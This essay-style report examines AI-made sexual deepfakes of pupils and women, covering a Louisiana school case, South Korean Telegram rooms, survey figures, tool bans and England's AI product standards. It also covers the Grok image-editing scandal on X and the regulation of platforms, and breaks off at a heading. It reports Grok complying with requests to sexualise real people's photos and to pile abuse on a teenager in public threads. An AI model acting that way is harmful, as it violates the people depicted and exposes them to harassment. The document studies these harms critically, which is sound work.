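Sexual deepfakes can be made from innocent photographs. CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* (2026) warned about the pictures families post at the start of term. In PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, a researcher explained that making a convincing fake used to take some technical skill, but a pupil can now do it with an app. Even when the fake is made, the company behind the app may not know that the person in the photograph is a child, or that she is the user's classmate.

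Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual exploitation, asked 1,200 young people whether they had made deepfakes of others. Education Week (2025) reported that 2% said they had, and that more than half of these had shared the pictures with friends or people at their school. That 2% is only about 24 people, but their answers are some evidence that people often make these pictures for an audience.

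A platform where the picture is shared can see more than the tool's maker, but it may still miss how the incident developed. In *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026), a summary of a webinar for companies' safety teams, the charity Thorn warns that online sexual contact can build up in stages but look like one isolated violation.

The target may not know that the picture exists. If she does, she may not want to describe it to a teacher, or may expect other pupils to punish her for telling. Some young people look for help elsewhere. *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, from the IWF, a British charity that gets images of child sexual abuse removed, describes hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves that they said someone had faked or manipulated.

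### How common are they, and how ready are schools?

The most detailed American figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation. Its *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) draws on surveys of students, teachers and parents conducted between June and August 2025. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published estimates for 11 countries in February 2026, based on research with Interpol and ECPAT, a network of charities. Education Week (2024) surveyed teachers, principals and district leaders. The results seem very inconsistent because the groups were answering different questions.

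| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 US students, grades 9–12 | Had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school | 12% |
| Laird and colleagues | 806 US teachers, grades 6–12 | The same | 8% |
| Laird and colleagues | The same 1,030 students | Had heard of any deepfake of someone associated with their school | 36% |
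| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Someone had made a deepfake nude of them | 6% |
| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries | Someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year | 4% in some countries |
| Education Week | More than 1,100 US educators | Believed a deepfake of some kind had misled their students | 67% |

Hearing about an incident is much more common than being its target. If pupils share fake nudes of eight girls in a school of 500 and half the school hears about it, a survey would find that 1.6% of pupils had been targets and 50% had heard of an incident. Teachers report fewer incidents than pupils do, presumably because pupils hide them from teachers. The 67% figure covers deepfakes in general, including fake videos of politicians, so it doesn't measure sexual images of classmates specifically.

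By this reasoning, Thorn's 6% is surprisingly close to CDT's 12%. Thorn's respondents could count pictures made by strangers, years ago, with no connection to a school. Surveys also tend to overstate rare experiences, because a few careless answers among 1,200 can add a percentage point or two.

The sharp rise in AI-related reports to the American tipline for child exploitation is weak evidence about schools. According to PBS, the reports covered 4,700 AI-generated abuse images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025. But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the tipline's AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it was collecting to train AI.

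CDT's surveys show no such growth. The share of students who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school fell from 15% to 12% in a year, a drop barely larger than chance could explain. CDT (2024) found that 40% of students had heard of a deepfake of any kind at their school, compared with 36% a year later. Both surveys predate the sexualised pictures that X's chatbot, Grok, produced in large numbers around the start of 2026.

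Students whose schools used AI in many ways were about three times as likely as other students to have heard of a sexual deepfake there (21%, against 6% or 7%). This looks like the kind of result a setting-level assessment should produce, since it compares schools by how much they use AI. But it doesn't show that classroom AI led to the deepfakes. The students themselves reported how much their schools used AI, and those who notice more AI use may also notice more of its effects.

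Few schools have prepared for sexual deepfakes. In CDT's survey, 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on them, and 10% had learned in training whom a student should tell. Among students, 15% had heard from their school how it would punish someone for sharing a sexual deepfake, and 11% had heard whom to tell about one. In Education Week's 2024 survey, over half of educators had received no training on deepfakes or thought their training was poor. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reported that many educators in a new survey still didn't know enough about the risk.

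### A school in Louisiana

At about seven in the morning on August 26, 2025, a 13-year-old girl at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, went with two friends to see the guidance counsellor. They had heard that boys were sharing fake nudes of girls at the school. An Associated Press report (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025) reconstructs the rest of the day, partly from testimony at the girl's disciplinary hearing.

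The girls hadn't seen the pictures, and the adults couldn't find them. The boys were using Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after people view them. A sheriff's deputy searched social media without success, and no pupil admitted anything. Meanwhile, other pupils were teasing the girl because there were pictures of her too. In the afternoon she asked to ring her father. According to her lawyer, quoted by Louisiana Radio Network, the answer was "We don't need to get parents involved right now."

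At two o'clock the principal checked again and concluded that there were no pictures. Fifteen minutes later the girl got on the school bus, where a boy was showing the pictures to a friend. Video from the bus showed at least half a dozen pupils circulating them. The girl slapped the boy, hit him again and asked why she was the only one doing anything. Two classmates then hit him, and the girl climbed over a seat, punched him and stomped on him.

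Somebody posted a video of the fight on Facebook, and people demanded that the school hold the attackers accountable. The district expelled her and sent her to an alternative school for more than ten weeks. She began skipping meals and stopped doing her assignments, which nobody noticed at first. Her father got her into therapy for depression and anxiety. Investigators eventually found fake nudes of eight girls and two adults. The sheriff's department charged two boys and decided not to charge her. In November the school board let her return on probation but kept the expulsion on her record, according to her family's account in KPEL.

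The superintendent said that staff had followed all their protocols and that the public had heard a one-sided story. The public account may be incomplete, because privacy law stops the district from revealing how it disciplined the boys. But if staff did follow every protocol, the protocols were part of the problem. The district's cyberbullying training dated from 2018, and its schools' guidance on AI was mainly about academic work.

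A test of the tool would have shown that it made fake nudes. Hollingsworth and Brook never name the tool, and the school's response that day did not depend on which one it was. An assessor who visited beforehand could have asked the staff what they would do if a pupil reported a picture that nobody could find. Their answers would have exposed the main weakness: adults took the missing picture as a reason to doubt the girls. The staff could have rung one girl's father, or kept her and the boy on separate buses, without seeing the picture.

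The assessor could also have asked pupils where they felt unsafe and whether they expected adults to believe them. At the hearing, the principal explained her doubts by saying, "Kids lie a lot," and pupils probably knew she thought so. Some of this is hindsight, since an assessor can't rehearse every emergency, and the staff were trying to investigate a real complaint within a day. But these questions are easy to ask, and the answers would be useful for other kinds of harassment too.

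The case also resembles that of Sara, the English girl whom services moved away while the group that had assaulted her stayed. In both cases, the authorities had a procedure for dealing with the girl's behaviour but no good one for dealing with the place where she was harmed. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, told Hollingsworth and Brook that when adults ignore digital harm, "the only moment that becomes visible is when the victim finally breaks."

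The case prompted two bills against using AI to create explicit images of children, according to Curtis (2026) in *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*. The sheriff could charge the boys under an existing Louisiana law, but the first charge came three weeks after the bus ride.

### South Korea's Telegram rooms

In South Korea, whole groups took part in making the pictures. Ko Narin, a reporter for the newspaper *Hankyoreh*, learned in 2024 that police were investigating fake sexual images of students at two universities, and she looked for more. As the BBC reported that September, she found rooms on Telegram, a messaging app, devoted to particular universities, high schools and even middle schools. Members posted photographs of girls they knew, and software turned these into sexual images within seconds. One group told people to supply several photographs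 of someone, with her name, age and the area where she lived. Lists circulating online named more than 500 schools and universities, though nobody had verified every entry.

Police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Of the 682 suspects they caught in 2024, 548 were teenagers, including 104 who were too young to prosecute.

Testing the software would have shown that it made sexual images on request, but not how the rooms worked. A group could require newcomers to hand over photographs of somebody they knew, so that every member had already wronged someone and had a reason not to report the others. In Bourdieu's terms, a boy gained capital by betraying a classmate. Sorting the rooms by school also gave members an audience who would recognise the girl. A safer image tool would not change any of this, although members would have less to share.

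An assessor in one of the schools might have learned what pupils thought of the pictures. When South Korea's education ministry surveyed 2,145 middle and high school pupils later in 2024, 55% gave pranks as a reason people made sexual deepfakes. The pupils were guessing at other people's motives, but their answers suggest that many boys could expect their friends to treat a fake as a joke.

Searching within the school would still have been the wrong way to find the culprits, because the chat room's members were anonymous and a room named after one school could include people from several others. A head teacher could learn that girls were frightened and removing their photographs from the internet, and could support them, but needed the police to gain access to the room. The relevant setting included both the school and the chat, so neither a head teacher nor Telegram could see all of it.

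In September 2024 the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. Police recorded 1,553 cases in the 12 months to October 2025, more than in 2024. The figures make it hard to argue that tougher penalties quickly solved the problem. They don't show that the law failed, though, because more victims may have come forward and police may have looked harder.

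### Would it be better to ban the tools?

Unlike a rule against mocking pictures, a ban would block few harmless uses, because there is rarely a good reason to digitally undress a real person in a photograph without their consent. It would also protect pupils in schools that no assessor will visit.

Enforcement has had some success. In November 2025, after a warning from Australia's eSafety regulator, a company blocked Australians from three services that people had used to make fake nudes of schoolchildren. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, and ten sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California by summer 2025. Yet in July 2025 the publication *Indicator* counted 85 such sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

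Britain's government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw creating or supplying nudification tools. Salaam (2026) was still urging schools to be ready for them the following September, in *The rise of nudification apps*, an article in the teachers' magazine *Tes*.

None of these figures measures how often pupils make sexual deepfakes of each other. A ban that misses some sites may protect pupils better than we would expect from the number of sites that survive, because a 13-year-old acting on impulse may give up after the second site fails to load, even though a determined adult will find another. If pupils started making these pictures because it became easy, making it harder should stop some of them. Filters on general-purpose image generators should help for the same reason. No filter covers software that people run on their own computers, but few 13-year-olds will take the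 trouble to set that up.

Banning AI in schools is a much weaker measure against this harm. ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) reports that New York City has stopped pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI in the 2026–27 school year, while high school students get classes on it twice a year. There may be good educational reasons for this policy, but it probably would not have protected the Louisiana girl. She was in eighth grade, which such a ban covers, but the pictures were on a boy's phone.

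A ban on tools does nothing about pictures that already exist. The Take It Down Act, an American law of May 2025, requires social media companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. In Louisiana, the girls went to the counsellor at seven in the morning and the fight began at about a quarter past two that afternoon. Even if they had sent a request at seven, a company that used the full 48 hours would have removed the pictures more than a day after the fight. The girls would also have had to find the pictures before they could ask anyone to remove them, and removal from a platform doesn't delete copies saved on phones.

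Even a perfect ban on deepfakes would leave schools with the older problem of people sharing real intimate images without consent. In CDT's survey, 26% of students had heard of this happening to someone from their school, compared with 12% for deepfakes. Victims of either need much the same help, so a school that learned to respond well to deepfakes would also protect students whose real images are shared.

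Some schools are trying to address deepfakes. Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, describes a new Illinois law that directs schools to cover them in their cyberbullying policies. At Buffalo Grove High School, one associate principal handles reports and can act on them quickly. The principal tells pupils to challenge each other when they see this happening, to try to change the unwritten rules. He has also arranged meetings between pupils after bullying, before they return to the same classroom. Such a meeting could help a girl who was targeted or be a second ordeal for her, and she should be free to refuse it. Banerji gives no evidence on whether any of these measures work.

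Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at CDT, told Banerji that the first reaction to a pupil's report can strongly affect how she recovers, and that policies should explain whom to tell as well as what the punishment is. In CDT's survey, 80% of students thought criminal penalties would effectively prevent people from sharing sexual deepfakes, while 65% thought schoolwide discussions of the harm to victims would. The students may be right that penalties are the better deterrent, but severe ones could also discourage reports, as may have happened at the English academy where girls feared what other pupils would do if a boy was excluded.

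### What England asks of products and schools

England has separate rules for companies that supply AI to schools and for the schools themselves. The Department for Education published its expectations for suppliers in January 2025 and issued an expanded version, *Generative AI: product safety standards*, a year later. Schools follow the statutory guidance *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, whose 2026 edition applies to the current school year.

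| Duties of the product and its supplier | Duties of the school |
|---|---|
| Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including on a pupil's own device when it uses a school account | Have suitable filtering and monitoring on school networks and devices, and review whether they work |
| Record prompts and replies, and alert staff to harmful ones | Have a designated safeguarding lead who deals with concerns |
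| Protect pupils' data and test the product before release | Train staff and teach pupils about online safety |
| Avoid manipulating pupils or encouraging emotional dependence, and respond to signs of distress | Respond to abuse between pupils, support the victim, and involve social care or police where necessary |

The supplier's duties mostly concern one pupil and one product, so a company can check many of them with per-conversation tests. Testers of educational chatbots have tended to use such tests. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop where participants tried to make chatbots misbehave. An assistant for history students accepted a false claim that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders and repeated it in later replies. A school would want the supplier to fix that error, but it has little to do with what happened on the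 bus.

Nudification tools fall outside the product standards in practice, because schools don't buy them. A pupil who uses an app at home, or over a mobile network at break, also avoids the school's filters. The school is then responsible for dealing with the consequences of a product it didn't choose and whose maker it may be unable to identify. English law has treated realistic fake sexual images of children as illegal since the 1990s, and government advice to schools on nude images covers AI-generated ones. That advice also tells staff not to view or copy such an image unless they can't avoid it, so a school shouldn't insist on seeing the picture before it takes a report seriously.

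The guidance for schools comes closer to a setting-level assessment than the product standards do. Under this guidance, schools have for several years been expected to give social workers information about harm outside the home, so that an assessment can take a child's surroundings into account. They have also been expected to consider, after sexual harassment or violence between pupils, whether "wider cultural issues" in the school allowed it to happen. A school that took this seriously would be doing Level 2 work, but a school could easily satisfy the guidance with an extra assembly instead, because it doesn't have to measure whether pupils are safer afterwards.

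Approved products could give schools information that they now lack. If every pupil in a year group used the same school chatbot, staff could see from its records that ten of them had asked for jokes about Maya on the same afternoon. If the pupils used chatbots from different companies, no company could discover this. The standards require alerts about harmful content, but ten mild jokes might not trigger one. Somebody would have to decide that a pattern of harmless requests was worth an adult's attention, and pupils who knew that staff could read the records might use another chatbot.

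## What did Grok's image editing on X show about platforms?

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and, by late 2025, also owned the social network X. Around the new year, X's users got Grok to turn ordinary photographs into millions of sexualised pictures and post them publicly. When a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate, the tool's maker can usually observe only one step of the incident. On X, xAI and X between them had the original photograph, the request, the picture, the replies and any complaint, so few developers have been better placed to assess a social setting before changing it.

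### From the edit button to the limits

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to someone else's photo, tag the account and ask for an edit, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. People were using this to undress women in photos well before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technology behind such images, cites a May 2025 report on the practice by the news site 404 Media. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, describes the requests as escalating throughout December.

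X then made editing easier by showing an "Edit Image" icon whenever a user hovered over a picture. The mobile app had offered the same function since at least April, but in a menu that was easy to overlook. Newswav, reposting an article from *The Independent*, dates the new icon to December 29, but some users had it earlier. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a December 25 post in which Musk invited people to try it, and Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported it on X's website by December 26. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the person who had posted the picture couldn't opt out and wasn't notified of the edit.

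On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a rocket with an undressed woman's body on top. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for the *New York Times* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They counted nearly 600,000 on the peak day.

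On January 8 or 9, depending on the source, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither limit applied to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private.

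### Three million images or 1.8 million?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8 and classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this scales up to about 3 million sexualised images out of a total of 4.6 million. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January and estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

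Chance explains almost none of the gap. If every label were correct, a random sample of 20,000 would put the Center's total within about 30,000 images of the right answer. The slightly different dates and totals don't explain much either, because applying the Center's 65% to the *Times*'s 4.4 million would still give almost 2.9 million.

The main difference is that the Center counted men and children as well as women, while the *Times* counted only women. The Center's definition therefore covers Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. Newswav gives the Center's figure for women as almost two million, close to the *Times*'s 1.8 million. But the share of women may have been larger. In a sample from AI Forensics, 81% of the images with people in minimal clothing showed women, and 81% of the Center's 3 million is about 2.4 million.

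The definitions and software could explain the rest. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach photo could qualify. The *Times* used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. An image counted only if both models flagged it, so a miss by either would lower the total. A model trained to recognise sexual content might also fail to flag a plain swimsuit.

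The Center's figure for children is much less certain, because it extrapolates from only 101 sexualised images of children in the sample to more than 23,000. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be appalling. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is stronger than the estimate supports, because the Center's definition includes swimwear and isn't a legal test.

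Two other counts show how much the result depends on the definition. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed the AI Forensics sample of 20,000 images. After X had imposed its limits, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had made an image.

| Count | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
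| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 – March 27 | A user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok made it | 3% |

The 65% and 3% figures don't show how much X's limits reduced the abuse, because the 3% figure uses a far stricter definition. AI Forensics' before-and-after comparison is better evidence. In its first sample, about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, and by January 13–14 the share was below 10%.

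None of these counts measures how many people objected to the edited pictures of them. Some users were editing photos of themselves, although the request was worded that way in only 57 of Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 confirmed cases.

### What X added to an image generator

Making a fake nude and posting it used to be separate steps, as Fontana and colleagues point out, but on X a single reply did both. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Over 24 hours in early January, Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). X's huge audience and Grok's ease of use could both explain the difference, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

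X also determined where the picture appeared. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. A woman who had posted a photo of herself could therefore find the altered version in the replies, as could her friends and colleagues. One woman replied "Immediately delete this" on January 5. A woman targeted with a private tool may never learn that the picture exists, which spares her the shock but prevents her from reporting it. On X, reporting may not have helped much. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which X quickly removed images that researchers reported for breach of copyright, but after three weeks had removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity.

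Users could also see what others had asked for and copy it. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, draws on 1,625 requests that CIR collected in one hour on January 7. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. CIR searched by keyword, which would exaggerate the repetition, and some users may have picked up their wording outside X. Still, Bouchaud describes a thread that looks very much like a pile-on. A teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok. Other users then told Grok to insult her looks, put her in a Nazi uniform and make a sexual image of her, and it complied every time. This resembles the cartoon story, except that the users were strangers rather than classmates and Grok posted each follow-up in the same thread.

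Men were targets too, though less often. CIR found that users asked Grok to make men look fat, "gross" or childish, and that the repetition suggested coordinated harassment. Testing only for nudity would miss much of this.

Musk's bikini picture was harmless as a single reply, and any sensible test would pass it. But Musk owns X, and he was treating the editing of bodies as a joke just as a new button made it easy for everyone. Indicator counted at least 30 posts from him celebrating Grok's features and users on January 7 and 8, when the abuse was already international news. In Bourdieu's terms, users who joined in had little reason to expect to lose capital.

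### Why the fourteenfold rise isn't an experiment

Musk's posts may not have caused all of the rise in the number of images, which grew about fourteenfold after them. The button had appeared only days earlier. It was available for much of the nine-day period before his posts, so it evidently didn't produce the surge at once. But people can take a week to notice a new feature, and viral pictures made with Grok also advertise it. Requests to undress people were already increasing, it was a holiday, and many users must have learned from the scandal itself what Grok could do.

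The button and the trend reached the same users within days of each other, so nobody can say what either would have done alone. X could have learned more by giving the button to only some users. It is also unclear whether users began asking for different things or just asked more often. Bouchaud's sample runs from December 25 to January 1, and much of it may come from the last two days, when the numbers jumped.

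### Would an ordinary test have been enough?

Users didn't have to trick Grok, so a tester could have found the most obvious problem in minutes by uploading a photograph of a clothed woman and asking Grok to put her in a bikini. CIR argues that X could have blocked much of the abuse by filtering a few repeated phrases, and notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, "have been far less visibly abused at scale".

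The word "visibly" matters because ChatGPT normally shows its pictures privately to one user, where researchers can't count them. Other companies' filters weren't perfect either. In tests, Google's Gemini refused one request for a sexualised celebrity image but fulfilled another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The change in Grok's own output is more convincing. The share of its images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10%. Charging for the feature would certainly reduce the number of images, since verified users had made only 22% of them before the limit, but it wouldn't obviously reduce that share unless paying users wanted very different pictures. A filter probably caused much of the drop, and xAI could have added one before Christmas.

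It had reason to after the press report in May. According to IT-Online, the European Commission had then sent X questions about Grok in September, though these also concerned its antisemitic posts. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. A company that doesn't act on problems it could find with a five-minute test is unlikely to act on a long study of its users. The Grok episode was mainly a failure of ordinary safety work, so it is weak evidence that developers need a new kind of assessment.

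Even so, a test of Grok's replies would not have measured how many people were affected. That number rose enormously between December 30 and January 2, though Grok's failure rate could have been the same on both days. The test also would not have shown that a teenager's harmless request would attract a crowd.

Some of the abuse was also harder to define than a request for a nude. In the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 60% of conversations involved making clothes more revealing, 20% changing the pose or camera angle, and 15% changing the fabric or making it transparent. Three-quarters combined at least two kinds of edit. A small change to a dress may be innocent, and the user's aim may become clear only from earlier messages or a second photo of the costume they want. Judging these cases requires a better per-conversation test that includes the whole thread and all its pictures, but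 it doesn't require a study of X's users.

In a setting-level assessment, reviewers would first have asked whose photographs a user can edit, whether the person in the photograph finds out and can refuse, and where the result appears. Anyone with access to the planned feature could have answered these questions in a day. The answers point to remedies that a filter can't provide, such as letting people opt out or sending an edited picture only to the user who asked for it. X later moved partly in this direction. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* reported in April that X had put Grok's editing tools in the window where users write their own posts. Users can still upload a picture of somebody else there, but X no longer prompts them to start from a stranger's post.

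Assessors could reasonably have expected some popular account to start a trend sooner or later, and asked how quickly X could stop it, even though they could not have foreseen the picture Musk would post on New Year's Eve.

### Can developers shift the blame?

A developer could use the claim that harm depends on the setting as an excuse. On January 3, Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. AI Forensics points out that xAI's terms also make users responsible for what Grok produces. A developer could go further and blame a hostile platform, presenting its model as a neutral tool.

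The users deserve blame, and a small number of them did much of the damage. Of the 839 users behind Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active alone accounted for 20%. Suspending those nine early could have prevented many of their cases, provided they didn't come back under other names. But the remaining 669 users had one confirmed case each and accounted for the other 44%. Only a change to Grok or X could have protected the people in those users' pictures, because any punishment would have come after the harm was done.

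AI Forensics argues that the developer and the platform should share responsibility. The misuse was foreseeable because the system did what users asked, and X put each picture one click away from more than 500 million people. The argument is especially strong here because xAI and X have the same owner, so xAI couldn't plausibly say it didn't know how X would use its model. If a developer sold an image model to an unrelated platform, each could more easily blame the other.

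A setting-level assessment can avoid this by adding to a developer's duties without cancelling any. A model that undresses people in photos on request has failed, however the platform's users behave. The lunch-tray cartoon broke no rule, and the chatbot's developer can fairly say that it didn't know about the year-group chat. That defence gets weaker once somebody has shown the developer that a feature, such as an offer to draw a sequel, repeatedly leads to pile-ons.

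### What the law makes platforms assess

Britain's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act already require some platforms to assess the risks they pose. The British duties cover services on which users can encounter each other's content. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by the British regulator Ofcom, these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content since March 2025. Since July 2025, those that children are likely to use have also had to assess the risks to children. Services must then take proportionate measures against the risks. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a service.

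SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is also examining whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes.

In the EU, the strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A platform must also send the European Commission a separate assessment before introducing a function with a critical impact on its risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

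In principle, this is close to a setting-level assessment, because the duties concern the whole service and so protect a woman who has never used Grok as well as the man who typed the request. But the platform assesses itself, and it can leave out the most important risks. Vergnolle examined the three annual reports X had produced under the EU law and found no assessment of Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". The reports dealt with protecting minors mostly through age checks and access to the platform, which don't protect a child whose photograph an adult has posted.

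Outside researchers have trouble checking such reports. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok in late 2025 through the EU law's procedure, and X refused. They instead collected public posts through ten of their own accounts, which probably broke X's rules.

Whether these laws cover a chatbot depends on where people use it. British law treats an AI-generated picture that a user shares on a social network like any other post. But according to Katten, a law firm, a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. ChatGPT's short-lived group chats would presumably have failed the first condition, because members could read each other's messages. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law limits its powers over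 standalone chatbots that produce sexual deepfakes. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI, the company that built the model, was outside its jurisdiction in the X investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

The EU has a similar gap. AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app. A separate law, the AI Act, treats AI systems as products and mostly regulates what developers do before release. Its new ban on nudification tools took effect in early December 2026, which should help with this harm.

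Most places where people share sexual deepfakes are much smaller than X. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They point out that the strongest EU duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad. Those duties would cover a single year group's chat only as a tiny part of whatever platform hosts it.

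### Where the cases against X stand

Ofcom opened its investigation on January 12, 2026, and had made no findings by its October 14 update. In February and March it audited X and Grok using its own accounts and devices. It also discovered that accounts without a verified age could, in some circumstances, reach pornography that X was supposed to keep behind age checks. X fixed this, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content.

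The narrower case may well move faster, and it still covers intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. But Ofcom has set aside, at least for now, whether X properly assessed the risks to children, the part of the case closest to contextual safeguarding. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year.

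The European Commission opened its case on January 26 and is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the separate assessment beforehand. On December 3, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, such as its blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. X is challenging that fine in court with the US government's support, according to the Associated Press report *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

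Eleven months without a decision isn't unusual. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on December 3, 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticised Meta for failing to analyse specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and for a risk that stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. By that standard, X will have difficulty defending three risk assessment reports that never assessed Grok. If the Commission finds that X broke the law, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

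## How can the safety of a setting be measured?

Suppose that adults groom two teenagers who hang around outside a fish-and-chip shop. Social workers help both teenagers, who are doing well a year later. Firmin and Lloyd (2024), in *Counting children and chip shops*, use a case like this to explain that an evaluation of contextual safeguarding has to cover whether the chip shop and its surroundings are safer, as well as whether the teenagers are.

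The original two teenagers can become safer without the chip shop becoming safer, or the reverse. The groomers may have moved on to two other teenagers. Or the owner may have chased all the teenagers away, so the pavement is safe only because no teenagers are there. Firmin and Lloyd point out that a safer chip shop could protect many young people over a long period. An evaluator who followed only the original pair could not tell whether this had happened.

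The pair are at least easy to count. At the chip shop, it is less obvious whether to count only customers or also the teenagers who stand outside and the people who walk past on their way home. The same problem arises in a school where pupils use AI, and the choice of whom to count can change the result by a factor of 3,000.

### Requests, pupils and witnesses

In an invented example, a school's 1,000 pupils ask an image generator for 20,000 pictures in a year. Four of the pictures are abusive. Each shows a different pupil, and 150 pupils see each one.

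| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that produced an abusive picture | 4 of 20,000 | 0.02% |
| Views that were of an abusive picture, if two people see each of the others | 600 of 40,592 | 1.5% |
| Pupils shown in an abusive picture | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Pupils who saw an abusive picture | Up to 600 of 1,000 | Up to 60% |

The last figure depends on how much the four audiences overlap. It would be 15% if the same 150 pupils saw every picture, and about 48% if each picture reached 150 pupils at random.

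All these percentages are correct. A developer choosing between two models needs the first, because it shows how often each model fails. A head teacher deciding whether to speak to one family or the whole school needs the last two.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose pupils make 40,000 requests the following year and six of the pictures are abusive. The failure rate has dropped by a quarter, from 0.02% to 0.015%, so the developer could truthfully announce that its product had become safer. But the school has become more dangerous, because the number of pupils targeted has risen by half.

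None of these figures measures how badly anyone was hurt. If all four pictures showed the same girl, the share of pupils targeted would fall to 0.1%, but she would probably be hurt more than any of the four pupils in the original example. An assessor should therefore also report how many times the worst-affected pupil was targeted.

### What Instagram published and what its users reported

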